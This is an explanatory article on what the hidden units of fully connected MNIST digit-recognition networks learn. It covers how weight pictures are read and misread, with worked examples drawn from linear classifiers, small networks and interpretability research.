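# Whole-digit templates or local strokes: what fully connected digit-recognition networks learn in their hidden units

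## The digits, the networks and the question

Handwritten digit recognition is the task of sorting images of single handwritten numerals into ten classes, 0 to 9. Teachers of machine learning have long used it to introduce neural networks, which are programs that compute an answer through layers of simple numerical units and learn the settings of those units from labelled examples. The simplest network for this task is a fully connected network, also called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each unit receives every output of the previous layer, so each unit in the first layer after the pixels receives the whole image. These networks classify most digits correctly, but it is harder to tell what their inner units respond to. The units might detect strokes and edges, as a person describing a digit would, or compare the image with a whole 3 or a whole 7, or do something that has no everyday name.

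### The MNIST images

Most of the evidence comes from networks trained on one collection, MNIST. *The MNIST Database*, by LeCun, Cortes and Burges, describes 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images drawn from two older collections of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Half of the images came from Census Bureau employees and half from high-school students, and no writer appears in both sets. Each image has 28 × 28 pixels (784 in all), and each pixel has a grey level from 0 (no ink) to 255 (full ink). Programs usually rescale these levels to between 0 and 1.

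The makers of MNIST shrank each digit to fit a 20 × 20 pixel box without changing its proportions, then placed its centre of mass at the centre of a 28 × 28 grid. So at most 400 of an image's 784 pixels contain ink, and the outermost pixels are nearly always blank. The scaling and centring also keep a given pixel in roughly the same position relative to the digit from one image to the next. For example, the middle pixel is usually blank in a 0 and inked in an 8.

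Classifiers rely closely on this alignment. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) reconstructed the preprocessing, whose exact steps had been lost, and found a rounding error that leaves the average centre of mass half a pixel away from the true centre. Correcting the error in the training images makes results on the standard test set substantially worse, although a half-pixel shift would hardly affect a classifier that used only the shape of a digit.

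Comparing whole images works fairly well when digits line up this closely. The results collected by LeCun, Cortes and Burges include nearest-neighbour classifiers, which store the training images and give a new image the label of the stored ones it most resembles, pixel by pixel. On images with no further preparation, one of these had an error rate of 5.0% and a later one 3.09%. A fully connected network with 300 hidden units had an error rate of 4.7%, and one with 800 hidden units and a different training objective had 1.6%. Because a nearest-neighbour classifier beat the 300-unit network without any stroke detectors, good accuracy on MNIST is poor evidence that a network has learned to detect strokes.

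### What a hidden unit computes

A hidden unit is a unit that lies between the pixels and the ten outputs. It computes

h = f(w·x + b)

where x is the list of the unit's inputs, w is a list of weights, one for each input, and b is a single number, the bias. The product w·x means: multiply each input by its weight and add up the results. An input with a positive weight pushes the sum up, an input with a negative weight pushes it down, and an input with a weight near zero hardly matters. The bias sets how large the weighted sum must be before the unit becomes active.

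The network then applies the activation function f to the result. Older networks use the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number z to a value between 0 and 1. Most newer ones use ReLU, which turns negative values into 0 and leaves positive values alone. Without f, two layers in a row would compute W₂(W₁x + b₁) + b₂, which multiplies out to a single weighted sum of the pixels for each class, so the hidden layer would add nothing to what ten output units could do on their own. The table of MNIST results gives an idea of how such a network would perform, since it lists a 12.0% error rate for a linear classifier, which has no hidden layer.

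A small network shows where the weights are. The lesson 3Blue1Brown's *But what is a Neural Network?*, from a widely watched series of animated mathematics lessons, uses 784 pixels, two hidden layers of 16 units each and 10 outputs. Its parameters, meaning all the numbers that training can change, add up as follows:

- pixels to first hidden layer: 784 × 16 weights + 16 biases = 12,560
- first to second hidden layer: 16 × 16 weights + 16 biases = 272
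- second hidden layer to outputs: 16 × 10 weights + 10 biases = 170

The network has 13,002 parameters, and about 97% of them lie between the pixels and the first hidden layer. Each unit in that layer has 784 incoming weights, one per pixel, so arranging them in a 28 × 28 grid produces an image, called a weight picture. A unit in the second hidden layer can't be viewed directly in this way, because its 16 incoming weights connect it to the first hidden layer rather than to pixels.

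Training sets these numbers. It starts from random weights, compares the network's outputs with the correct labels for a few images, moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and then repeats the process with more images. Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* does this with a 74-line program in its first chapter, *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*. With 30 hidden units and 30 passes through the training images, the program classified 95.42% of the test images correctly at its best. The error depends only on the ten outputs, so training does not require the hidden units to be anything a person could recognise.

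### Full connection and convolution

A fully connected network has no information about which pixels are neighbours. LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998) point out in *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* that the pixels can be presented in any fixed order without affecting the outcome of training. If someone scrambles the 784 pixels of every image in the same way, the digits look like noise to a person, but the network's task is essentially unchanged because each weight moves with its pixel. Nielsen writes in his chapter on deep learning that such a network treats distant and neighbouring pixels "on exactly the same footing".

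Pixels that lie close together tend to have similar values, because a pen leaves continuous lines. These correlations remain even if the pixels of every image are scrambled in the same way, so a fully connected network could in principle learn from its training images which pixels are neighbours. A convolutional network has this information built in.

The first layer of a convolutional network consists of filters. A 5 × 5 filter is a grid of 25 weights with one bias. The network places the filter over the top left corner of the image, computes f(w·x + b) from the 25 pixels underneath, then moves the filter one pixel at a time across and down the image, repeating the computation at each position. The filter fits into 24 positions along each 28-pixel side, which gives 24 × 24 = 576 units. Each unit takes its input from a different patch but uses the same weights and bias, so a filter that responds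 to a short vertical edge responds to it anywhere in the image. Twenty such filters need 20 × 26 = 520 parameters, compared with 23,550 for a fully connected first layer of 30 units.

A unit's receptive field is the set of pixels that can affect it. The term comes from the study of vision, where neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to features such as lines in a limited part of the visual field. In a convolutional network, the first layer's receptive fields are small because the designer left out all the other connections. In a fully connected network, every first-layer unit starts with the whole image as its receptive field, and the interesting question is how much of the image still affects the unit appreciably after training. Researchers use "local receptive field" both for fields made small by design and for fields that become small through training, so a reader has to check which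 is meant.

The two designs are more similar than this suggests. The 576 units of a convolutional filter can be written as a fully connected layer in which each unit has 784 weights, all but 25 of them zero. A fully connected layer can therefore have local detectors, but whether training produces them is an empirical question.

### Edges, then loops, then digits

Many readers first meet these networks together with an expectation about what the hidden layers do. The 3Blue1Brown lesson bases this expectation on how a person recognises digits, with a 9 seen as a loop on top of a line and an 8 as two loops. A unit in the second hidden layer might likewise become active for any loop near the top of the image, and the output layer would only have to learn which parts make up which digit. A loop consists of short edges, and units in the first hidden layer might each respond to one of those. 3Blue1Brown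 calls this "a hope that we might have" and postpones the question of whether the network works this way. The later lesson *Analyzing our neural network* describes the trained first-layer weights as "almost random".

Nielsen's version has a single hidden layer. He introduces it to explain why the network has ten outputs when four binary outputs would be enough to number ten digits. He asks the reader to "suppose for the sake of argument" that four hidden units each detect one part of a 0, and that these parts together make up the whole figure. If all four units are active, the image is probably a 0. Such parts are useful for an output that stands for one digit, but a binary place in the digit's number has no obvious connection with any shape. Nielsen adds that "this is all just a heuristic" and that the network need not work this way.

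Both texts offer a conjecture and label it as one, though people can easily lose the label when they retell it. The conjecture is attractive because it matches how people describe digits and the reasoning behind convolutional networks. LeCun and colleagues explain that early units in those networks extract edges, endpoints and corners, which later layers combine. For example, an endpoint at the upper left, a corner at the upper right and another endpoint near the bottom make a 7. They also applied a form of this idea to fully connected networks. They wrote that a large enough one could learn to tolerate shifts in position, but it would probably end up with several units that carry similar weight patterns at different places, and it would need a very large number of training examples. MNIST digits are already centred, so a network trained on them has less need to learn this tolerance.

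The argument from parts also has a gap. Nielsen's part detector gives large weights to the pixels that overlap with the part and small weights to the rest. This method works just as well for a complete 0 as for a quarter of one. Nothing in h = f(w·x + b) favours the smaller pattern, and for aligned digits the larger one might be more directly useful to the output layer.

### Spread and class selectivity

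The conjecture claims that a first-layer unit's weights matter only in a small part of the image, and that the unit is useful for several digits, as an edge at the top right would be for 2, 3, 7 and 9. Either claim can be true without the other, because how far a unit's weights spread over the image is a separate property from whether the unit stands for one class. Three kinds of unit recur in the literature, and their differences can be seen by imagining a picture of each one's weights, with positive weights bright, negative weights dark and zero mid-grey.

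A *local unit* has its large weights in one small region. Its picture is an even grey except for, say, a short bright bar near the top right with a dark band above and below it. The dark bands make the unit respond to a line but not to a blob. If eight pixels in a row each have a weight of +1, and the eight pixels above and the eight below each have a weight of −½, a thin line of ink along the bright row gives a sum of 8. A solid block of ink over all three rows gives 8 − 4 − 4 = 0.

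A *template* is a hidden unit that supports one digit's class and whose incoming weights resemble that whole digit, covering most of the area where digits appear. For example, a picture of the weights might show a blurred bright 3 with dark patches on its left side, where extra ink would turn the 3 into an 8. The unit's outgoing weight to the output for 3 would be strongly positive. Researchers in associative memory, the study of how networks store and recall patterns, call such a unit a prototype.

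A *distributed feature* spreads just as widely, but its picture shows bright and dark blotches all over the drawing area that don't resemble any digit. Its activity might raise the scores of 2, 3 and 7 and lower those of 4 and 6. The output layer must add up many of these units to reach an answer, because no single one determines it.

Researchers have put numbers on both properties. For spread, Ingrosso and Goldt, in *Data-driven emergence of convolutional structure in neural networks* (2022), use the inverse participation ratio, the sum of the fourth powers of the weights divided by the square of the sum of their squares:

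IPR = Σ wᵢ⁴ / (Σ wᵢ²)²

The score is 1 for a unit with all its weight on one pixel and 1/784, or about 0.001, for a unit with 784 weights of equal size. *Nonlinear dynamics of localization in neural receptive fields* (2025) uses the same ratio and treats values near 1 as a sign that the weights are localised and values near 0 as a sign that they are not. That reading needs care on MNIST, because a unit with 25 equal weights in a 5 × 5 block scores only 0.04. The ratio also does not depend on position, so 25 equal weights scattered over the whole image score 0.04 too. *On How Iterative Magnitude Pruning Discovers Local Receptive Fields* (2024) measures distance instead. It fits a two-dimensional bell curve to the relative positions of the pixels still connected to a unit after small weights are removed, and takes the widths of the curve as the extent of the field.

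For the second property there is the class selectivity index, which Morcos and colleagues, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), applied to an MNIST network with two hidden layers, among others. It compares a unit's mean activity for its favourite class, μ_max, with its mean activity for all the other classes, μ_rest:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

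A ReLU unit that is active only for 3s scores 1, and one that is equally active for every digit scores 0. A unit with a mean activation of 3 for the class it responds to most and 1 for the rest scores 0.5. A unit with a low score can still be useful, because, as Morcos and colleagues note, a unit that carries a little information about every class also scores low. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) defines a related index and associates high values with a localist code, where single units stand for single classes, and low values with a distributed one.

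Neither number can be inferred from the other. A unit with a positive bias, negative weights on a few pixels at the centre of the image and zero weights elsewhere is active when the centre is blank. This happens mostly with 0s, so the unit is local yet quite selective for one class. A unit whose weight picture fills the whole drawing area is not local, but it is a template only if the picture also looks like a digit and the unit supports that digit's class. Some global units will not be templates, such as one that favours a single class but whose weights resemble nothing in particular.

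## How a picture of a unit's weights is read, and when it misleads

People usually read a picture of a unit's weights as the image that would activate the unit most strongly. This reading follows from the weighted sum only under conditions that digit images and trained networks often don't meet.

### Why the weights look like an input

The weighted sum w·x equals |w| |x| cos θ, where |w| and |x| are the lengths of the two lists (the square root of the sum of their squares) and θ is the angle between them. If every image has the same length |x|, the sum is largest when θ is zero, that is, when x is a positive multiple of w. In their lecture slides *How Neural Networks See (Part 1)*, Guerzhoy and Zhang (2018) conclude that a unit's weighted sum is larger when the image looks like the weights, and add that all the inputs should therefore have similar magnitudes.

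Length matters, for example, when a unit has weights (1, 1, 0) on three pixels. The faint image (0.5, 0.5, 0) matches the weights perfectly and gives a sum of 1. The image (1, 1, 1) matches less well because it also has ink on the third pixel, but it gives a sum of 2. MNIST digits vary a lot in the amount of ink, so a bold 8 that crosses a unit's bright pixels can activate the unit more than a thin digit of exactly the right shape.

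Ink also can't be negative, so if w has negative entries, no real image is a multiple of w. Among images of fixed length with no negative pixels, the one that gives the largest sum copies the positive weights and is blank everywhere else. The bright part of a weight picture therefore shows the shape that raises the sum most, and the dark part shows where ink lowers it. Two units with the same bright part but different dark parts reach their largest sum on the same image, though they respond differently to most other images.

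Even when all these conditions hold, the argument shows only which image produces the strongest response. The unit reduces 784 pixel values to one weighted sum, and an image can change in 783 independent ways without changing that sum. A strong response is therefore weak evidence that the image looked like the picture of the weights.

### Weights that cancel a disturbance

A weight can be large on a pixel that carries no information about what the unit detects. The standard example comes from brain imaging, where researchers combine many measurement channels into one weighted sum and then want to know which channels matter. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two channels, which can just as well be two pixels:

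x₁ = s + d
x₂ = d

Here s is the signal and d is a disturbance. The weights (1, −1) recover the signal exactly, since x₁ − x₂ = s. In a picture of these weights the two pixels look equally important, one bright and one dark, but pixel 2 contains only the disturbance, which its negative weight subtracts from pixel 1.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and distinguish them from the pattern, which is the way the signal appears in the data. For a single weighted sum, multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the pixels gives the pattern, up to a scale factor. The covariance of two pixels is a measure of how far they rise and fall together. If s and d are independent and each has variance 1, pixel 1 has variance 2, pixel 2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. The product is:

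[[2, 1], [1, 1]] × (1, −1) = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0)

This is correct, because the signal is in pixel 1 only. Each entry of the product is the covariance between one pixel and the unit's weighted sum, so anyone with the network and the images can compute it. For a model with several outputs, the formula is A = Σₓ W Σₛ⁻¹, where the columns of W are the filters, Σₓ is the covariance of the inputs and Σₛ is the covariance of the outputs.

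A misleading weight can also be large and positive. In another example from the same work, two classes have different averages on channel 1 but identical averages on channel 2. Because the noise in the two channels is correlated, the best linear classifier uses both, with weights proportional to (1, 2), so channel 2 gets the larger weight even though it doesn't distinguish the classes by itself. The classifier's output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class, compared with 0.83 for channel 1 alone.

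A pixel that is independent of the signal can still be informative about it once another pixel is known. If x₁ is 3, the signal might be anything, but if x₂ is also 3, the signal must be 0. *cc-Shapley* (2026) describes this as collider bias, an association between two independent quantities that appears only when a common effect of both is held fixed.

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, go further and argue that the disturbance largely determines the direction of the weights. In the two-pixel case, the weights must be at right angles to the disturbance. If the disturbance is twice as strong in pixel 2, so that x₂ = 2d, the best weights change to (1, −½), although the signal has not changed. If instead the disturbance keeps its original strength and the signal spreads to pixel 2 at half strength, the weights become (2, −2). The picture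 then has more contrast but the same pattern as the original, even though the signal now reaches both pixels.

Noise that is independent from pixel to pixel has the opposite effect. No choice of weights can subtract it, so the best way to limit its effect is to keep the weights small and pointed along the signal. Kindermans and colleagues note that adding such noise acts like a penalty on the squares of the weights. If each pixel in the two-pixel example also has independent noise of variance λ, the weights with the smallest average squared error are (1 + λ, −1) / (1 + 3λ + λ²). With λ = 0 they are (1, −1), with λ = 1 they are (0.4, −0.2), and with λ = 9 they are about (0.092, −0.009), which is nearly the true pattern scaled down. Two networks trained on the same digits with different penalties can therefore have quite different weight pictures, and the stronger penalty will tend to produce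 pictures that look more like the signal.

Kindermans and colleagues tested every unit of VGG16, a large convolutional network for photographs. They compared two estimates of the part of the input that drives a unit, one along the unit's weights and one along a direction learned from the data. They removed each estimate from the input and measured how much information about the unit's output was left. Less was left after removing the estimate along the learned direction, and they conclude that the units work largely in the regime where weights cancel disturbances. VGG16 is very different from a small digit network, so this result makes cancellation plausible for MNIST but doesn't show how common it is there.

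Removing the correlations between pixels before training does not always solve this problem. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests such transformations on a two-variable problem where one variable is pure noise. It finds that after sphering, which makes the inputs uncorrelated with equal variance, the best model still has a non-zero weight on the noise variable. The same happens in the two-pixel example, where the best weights after symmetric sphering are about (0.89, −0.45). Sphering mixes the original pixels, so the new "pixel 2" no longer holds only the disturbance.

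*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) restates the two-pixel example and notes that the problem also affects common methods for explaining non-linear models. Brain-imaging researchers still use the covariance correction. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* applies it to magnetic recordings of brain activity, but keeps only the size of each corrected value, because class labels, regularisation and correlations between sources can all affect the sign.

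In a digit network, a hidden unit's filter, meaning its weights, shows how much of the image the unit depends on, because a pixel with zero weight can't affect it. The unit's pattern shows which arrangements of ink go along with its activity. Suppose a unit has a single non-zero weight, on a pixel near the top of the image. Its pattern is the covariance of every pixel with that one. Because pen strokes are continuous and digits have typical shapes, the pattern will extend well beyond the pixel and may even look like part of a digit, although the unit depends on only one pixel. A smooth, digit-like pattern is therefore not evidence of a template if the weights themselves lie in one corner.

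### Pixels that are blank in every image

Some of what appears in a weight picture was there before training. Gradient descent changes a first-layer weight in proportion to

∂L/∂wᵢ = δ xᵢ

where L is the network's error, xᵢ is the value of pixel i, and δ is the rate at which the error changes with the unit's weighted sum. If pixel i is 0 in every training image, this product is always 0 and the weight keeps its random starting value. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, use this fact in a proof about networks whose data occupy only some of the available dimensions. Training leaves the weights along the unused dimensions exactly where they started.

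The starting weights are drawn from a bell curve with variance 1/d, where d is the number of inputs. For MNIST this gives a standard deviation of 1/28, or about 0.036. A picture of the trained weights then has a border of grey static around whatever the unit has learned in the middle. The static has no effect on ordinary digits, because their border pixels are zero.

Leftover starting weights on always-blank pixels can distort measurements of spread, though. The 5 × 5 block of equal weights described earlier has an inverse participation ratio of 0.04. If each of those weights is 0.1, and the 108 pixels in the outermost ring are always blank and still have their starting weights, the ratio falls to about 0.02, the same as for a unit with 50 equal weights, even though the unit responds to every digit exactly as before.

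Weight decay, a common addition to training that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, removes the static. It is equivalent to a penalty on the squared weights. With step size η and penalty λ, Melamed and colleagues show that an untrained weight is multiplied by (1 − ηλ) at every step. If η is 0.1 and λ is 0.001, about 37% of the starting value remains after 10,000 steps and less than 1% after 50,000. *Spectral Adapter* (2024) similarly notes that with any non-zero weight decay, the untrained part of the weights is exactly zero at the optimum, though training that stops short of the optimum may leave some of it. A clean border is therefore a sign of weight decay or small starting weights, and is little evidence of what the unit has learned.

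The same thing happens less completely inside the drawing area. Images of digits vary much more along some directions (weighted combinations of pixels) than along others. Melamed and colleagues calculate that 86 directions account for 90% of the variance in MNIST and 153 account for 95%, so the other 631 account for only the last 5%. Training moves the weights slowly along directions in which the images hardly vary, so some of the initial noise probably survives there. Because neighbouring pixels are correlated, these directions are mostly fine-grained alternations of light and dark, and some of the speckle in the middle of a weight picture may be this leftover noise.

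Rescaling the pixels changes the picture of a unit's weights. Many programs convert the grey levels to run from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, so a blank pixel has the value −1. The gradient for a border weight is then −δ instead of 0. The gradient for the bias is δ, so plain gradient descent moves every always-blank pixel's weight by the same amount as the bias, in the opposite direction. The static remains, but the whole border becomes lighter or darker. This can easily look like a learned preference for a blank or inked frame, but the border weights have only acted as extra copies of the bias. Subtracting one average value from all pixels has a similar effect, but subtracting each pixel's own average avoids it by returning always-blank pixels to 0.

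### Outgoing weights and the other units

A picture of a unit's incoming weights doesn't show which class the unit supports. Guerzhoy and Zhang explain that the meaning of a high input to a hidden unit depends on how the unit is connected to the output layer. A unit whose picture looks like a 3 might raise the score for 3, or it might lower the score for 8 and do nothing for 3. Only differences between the ten outgoing weights matter, because adding the same amount to every logit (a class's score before it is converted to a probability) leaves the probabilities unchanged. So a unit with an outgoing weight of +2 to every class has no influence on the answer, whatever its picture looks like.

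The other units matter as well. Take two ReLU units that receive three pixels and feed one output:

- unit A has weights (1, 1, 0), bias 0 and outgoing weight 1
- unit B has weights (0, 1, 1), bias −1 and outgoing weight −1

For the image (1, 1, 1), A's activity is 2 and B's is 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1. When both units are active, the output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₂ + x₃ − 1) = x₁ − x₃ + 1, so together they act as a single set of weights (1, 0, −1) and the middle pixel has no effect. Yet the middle pixel is bright in both weight pictures, and a reader who saw only the pictures would probably call it the most important of the three.

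For the image (1, 0.5, 0), B's weighted sum is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so ReLU sets it to 0. Only A is active, and the output is x₁ + x₂ = 1.5. The effective weights are (1, 1, 0), so a little more ink on the middle pixel raises the output. That pixel affects the output for one image and not for another, even though the network's weights are the same.

### The template a ReLU network applies to one image

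This calculation works for a ReLU network of any size. Let the rows of W be the incoming weights of the hidden units, b their biases, V the outgoing weights and c the biases of the output units. For a given image x, let D(x) be a matrix with a 1 on the diagonal for each active hidden unit, a 0 for each inactive one and zeros off the diagonal. The logits are then

z(x) = V D(x) (Wx + b) + c = [V D(x) W] x + [V D(x) b + c]

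The first bracket has one row of 784 numbers per class, and each row can be displayed as an image. The row for class 3 is the sum of the weight pictures of all active hidden units, each multiplied by that unit's weight to class 3. A deeper network has a longer product, with one D for each hidden layer, but the result is still a set of weights on the pixels plus a constant.

In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) prove this for a large family of fully connected and convolutional networks, and call each row a signal-dependent template. The row for a class equals the gradient of that class's logit with respect to the pixels, which standard software computes in one step. The template is exact for ReLU networks, but for smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid it is only an approximation near the given image. It stays the same as long as the same units are active. A layer of 30 ReLU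 units has up to 2³⁰ (about a billion) combinations of active and inactive units, so the network can have far more than ten templates.

When Balestriero and Baraniuk write that deep networks "are template matching machines", the template they mean belongs to a class and an image, not to a single hidden unit. It is a sum over hidden units, and it doesn't restrict what any one of them looks like. Every ReLU network matches templates in this sense, even one built entirely from stroke detectors, whose class templates can still cover the whole digit.

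Resemblance to a digit is also weaker evidence than it looks. Balestriero and Baraniuk show the templates that a small convolutional network produces for an MNIST image of an 8. They find the templates' resemblance to an 8 or an "anti-8" intriguing, but concede that templates can look incoherent. They also analyse an idealised network that can choose any templates for each training image, within a limit on their total size. The template for the correct class is then a multiple of the image itself, and the templates for the other classes are negative copies of it, each with one ninth of the strength when there are ten classes. In this ideal case, a template that looks like an 8 is a copy of the input image, not a general idea of an 8 stored in the weights.

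The constant in the second bracket doesn't appear in any picture, but it can determine which digit the network chooses. Balestriero and Baraniuk trained a larger convolutional network on MNIST in several ways, then classified the images with and without the constant. A network trained without biases classified 99.4% of the test images correctly using its templates alone. Another network had biases and batch normalisation, which recentres and rescales the activity inside a network during training. Its accuracy was 99.5% with the constant but only 81.9% without it, so its templates alone don't fully explain how it classifies digits.

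### Colour scales and the choice of units

The same weights can suggest different conclusions depending on the grey scale used to draw them. Suppose a unit's weights run from −0.1 to 0.5 and a program assigns black to the lowest value and white to the highest. Zero then falls one sixth of the way from black to white, so pixels that have no effect look dark, as though ink there would lower the unit's input. A scale with zero fixed at mid-grey avoids this. Balestriero and Baraniuk use such a scale for their templates, with black for large negative values and white for large positive ones.

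A single outlying weight can make a global unit look local. If one weight is 1 and the others form a faint digit at 0.05, a linear scale shows one bright dot on an even grey background. Cutting off the scale at 0.05 makes the digit visible but hides how much larger the outlier is.

If each picture has its own scale, a unit with weights around 0.01 looks as bold as one with weights around 1. A shared scale shows the difference in size, but that difference may not matter much. Multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its picture ten times stronger without changing the network's answers. The strength of a picture therefore doesn't measure a unit's importance unless it is combined with the outgoing weights.

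The choice of which units to show can also mislead. A figure usually has room for perhaps a dozen pictures. If a network has 300 hidden units, twelve striking pictures of whole digits could come from just 4% of them, and another author could fill the same space with twelve strokes from the same network. Such a figure shows that these units exist, but not that they are typical. Some units may also have learned nothing. A ReLU unit that is inactive for every training image has a gradient of zero, so without weight decay its picture is still the random noise it started with.

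### Units beyond the first hidden layer

Everything so far concerns weights that connect directly to pixels. In *Visualizing Weights* (*Distill*, 2021), Voss, Cammarata and colleagues observe that researchers often show first-layer weights but rarely any others. In a fully connected network, the first-layer units have no natural order. Arranging a second-layer unit's weights in a square produces meaningless shapes, because renumbering the first-layer units would completely rearrange the picture. In a convolutional network, deeper weights still have a position in the image, and several of the display methods Voss and colleagues suggest depend on this.

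One of their methods does carry over. Multiplying the weight matrices of successive layers gives what they call expanded weights. For a second-layer unit, these are the sum of the first-layer weight pictures, each multiplied by its weight to that unit. The result has 784 entries and can be viewed as an image, but it can be badly wrong because it ignores the activation function. Suppose two ReLU units have weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1) on two pixels, and both have a weight of +1 to the next unit. That unit then receives |x₁ − x₂|, which depends on both pixels. But its expanded weights are (1, −1) + (−1, 1) = (0, 0), so the image is blank.

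Voss and colleagues describe a real case of this in InceptionV1, a convolutional network for photographs. Some of its units respond to a boundary between fine texture and smooth areas, whichever side the texture is on. Units two layers earlier strongly influence them, positively in some contexts and negatively in others, and these influences cancel in the expanded weights. As alternatives, Voss and colleagues suggest computing the gradient for a particular image, which takes the activation function into account, or finding the largest gradient one unit can have with respect to another.

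The article also acknowledges that the number of weights is a problem. It generally examines the largest ones and explicitly leaves open how much of a network's behaviour depends on the long tail of small ones. The same doubt applies to pictures of first-layer weights, where hundreds of faint weights can add up to as much as a few bright ones.

### What to check in a published weight picture

A reader who meets a weight picture as evidence for strokes or for whole digits can reasonably ask for the following:

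- Pictures of every unit, or of a random sample, with zero at mid-grey, a stated scale and a stated range of pixel values.
- The starting weights, or better, the trained weights minus the starting weights. With pixels between 0 and 1 and no weight decay, the difference is exactly zero wherever the training images are always blank, so the static in the border disappears.
- The covariance of each pixel with the unit's weighted sum, next to the weights. If a unit looks like a 3 in both, cancelled disturbances are a less likely explanation for the resemblance.
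- The unit's outgoing weights to all ten classes and its average activity for each. A 3-shaped unit that raises the score for 3 no more than the scores for 5 and 8 is not a template for 3.
- An experiment on the unit. If someone claims that it detects a stroke at the top right, setting all its weights outside that area to zero should hardly change its activity on test images. If its activity changes a lot, the faint weights elsewhere were doing part of the work.
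- The same count of unit types from several training runs with different random starting weights, since one network may have an unusual share of either kind.

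## What the weight pictures of trained digit networks show

The published weight pictures that look most like digits come from the simplest digit networks, which have no hidden layer.

### No hidden layer

A linear classifier connects the 784 pixels directly to the ten outputs, so it has ten weight pictures, one for each class. ml4a, an online introduction to machine learning, shows all ten pictures for a classifier trained on MNIST. They look like blurred digits, as if someone had averaged many images of each class. The picture for 0 has a dark centre, because 0s are usually blank there while other digits usually have ink.

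A simple training rule shows where these shapes come from. Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky, in *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides, start with small random weights. For each training image, they add a little to the weights from the inked pixels to the correct class, then subtract the same amount from the weights from those pixels to whichever class the network guessed. If the guess was right, the two changes cancel. The final weights for class c are therefore

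w_c = starting weights + ε × (sum of the c images the network got wrong − sum of the other images it took for c)

where ε is the size of one step and an image counts once for every mistake. The bright part of the picture comes from examples of the digit that the network missed, and the dark part from other digits that it confused with it. Every addition to one class also comes with an equal subtraction from another, so the changes to the ten pictures add up to zero at every pixel. Training can't make a pixel brighter in all ten.

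The pictures emphasise the features that distinguish the digits. In *A simple example of learning*, the recorded version of the lecture, Hinton describes them as "not quite templates" and points out that the picture for 9 has no positive weights below the halfway line. The lower half of a 9 looks much like the lower half of a 7, so the network has to tell them apart by the loop or the bar at the top. In the formula, the stems of 9s that the network missed and 7s that it mistook for 9s largely cancel.

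Even so, a linear classifier is the clearest case of templates in a digit network. The weights for 3 look like a 3, and the connections ensure that they affect only the score for 3. With a hidden unit, a researcher would have to check the outgoing weights to see which scores it affects. ml4a suggests that limiting each weight to a single class in some sense forces the network to learn templates. Hidden units can affect several classes, so the pictures from a linear classifier are poor evidence of what hidden units will learn.

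One template per digit gives only moderate accuracy. The linear classifier in the MNIST table has an error rate of 12.0%, which LeCun and colleagues report falls to 8.4% if the digits' slant is removed first. This improvement is expected, because a slanted digit overlaps less with an upright template. A personal project page, *Handwritten Digit Classification with Softmax*, reports 92% accuracy for a single linear layer trained with a different objective, and its weight pictures are also digit-shaped. Hinton and colleagues call the templates rigid. They explain that the predicted class is the one whose template overlaps most with the ink, and that people write digits in too many ways for one shape per class to be enough.

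The pictures also depend on how training penalises large weights. An example from the Python library scikit-learn trains a linear digit classifier with a penalty on the absolute values of its weights. The penalty sets about 75% of the weights to exactly zero, and the classifier labels 82.5% of the test images correctly. Each class still has its own set of weights, but that set uses only about 200 pixels on average.

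### One hidden layer of ten units

ml4a next inserts ten hidden units between the pixels and the outputs. Ten units would be enough for one template per digit, but the pictures no longer look like the ten classes. Some resemble pseudo-digits, and others resemble half loops, diagonal lines and holes.

ml4a also shows the outgoing weights, which most published weight pictures leave out. The output for 0 favours hidden units with bright weights around the outer rim, where the line of a 0 usually runs, and disfavours units with bright weights in the middle. The output for 1 does nearly the opposite. A unit with a bright rim can therefore raise the score for 0 and lower the score for 1, and each score combines several units. ml4a sees an advantage in this: different combinations can support the same class, so the network can recognise different kinds of 0.

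These units behave like distributed features, since they contribute to several classes. The half loops and diagonals are the closest thing to stroke detectors in this network, but ml4a identifies them by visual inspection. Its images show the lowest weight in black and the highest in white, so what looks like half a loop may have weaker weights elsewhere that are hard to see.

### Two hidden layers of 16 units

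The 3Blue1Brown network has more layers, and its first hidden layer has slightly more units. It classifies about 96% of new images correctly, and 3Blue1Brown says that changes to the hidden layers can raise this to about 98%. The network's first-layer pictures look almost random, with some loose patterns and "strange blobby shapes" instead of the hoped-for edges. An interactive demonstration lets readers view the picture of any unit in that layer, not just a selection.

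The network therefore reaches 96% accuracy without the expected edge detectors. Its weight pictures don't look like whole digits either. With only 16 units for ten classes, each unit probably has to contribute to recognising several digits, so a wider network might have more room for specialised units.

3Blue1Brown also gives the network an image of random noise, and the network confidently classifies it as a 5 instead of leaving all ten outputs low or activating them about equally. 3Blue1Brown attributes this confidence to the training, in which every image was a clear, centred digit and the objective never rewarded uncertainty. A high score for 5 therefore doesn't guarantee that the image looks like a digit, and the network has no reliable way to signal that an image is unfamiliar.

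The test does not show that hidden units are templates. Rearranging the 784 incoming weights of every first-layer unit in the same way would turn any digit or stroke in the weight pictures into static. But if each noise pixel is drawn independently from the same distribution, this would not change the statistics of the network's answers over a large set of noise images, because the noise has no spatial pattern for the weights to match. A network could therefore classify noise as a confident 5 whether its weight pictures show templates, strokes or blotches.

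Noise images also have ink on the border, where digits never have any. Training may not have changed the weights there, so part of the network's answer to noise may come from their random starting values.

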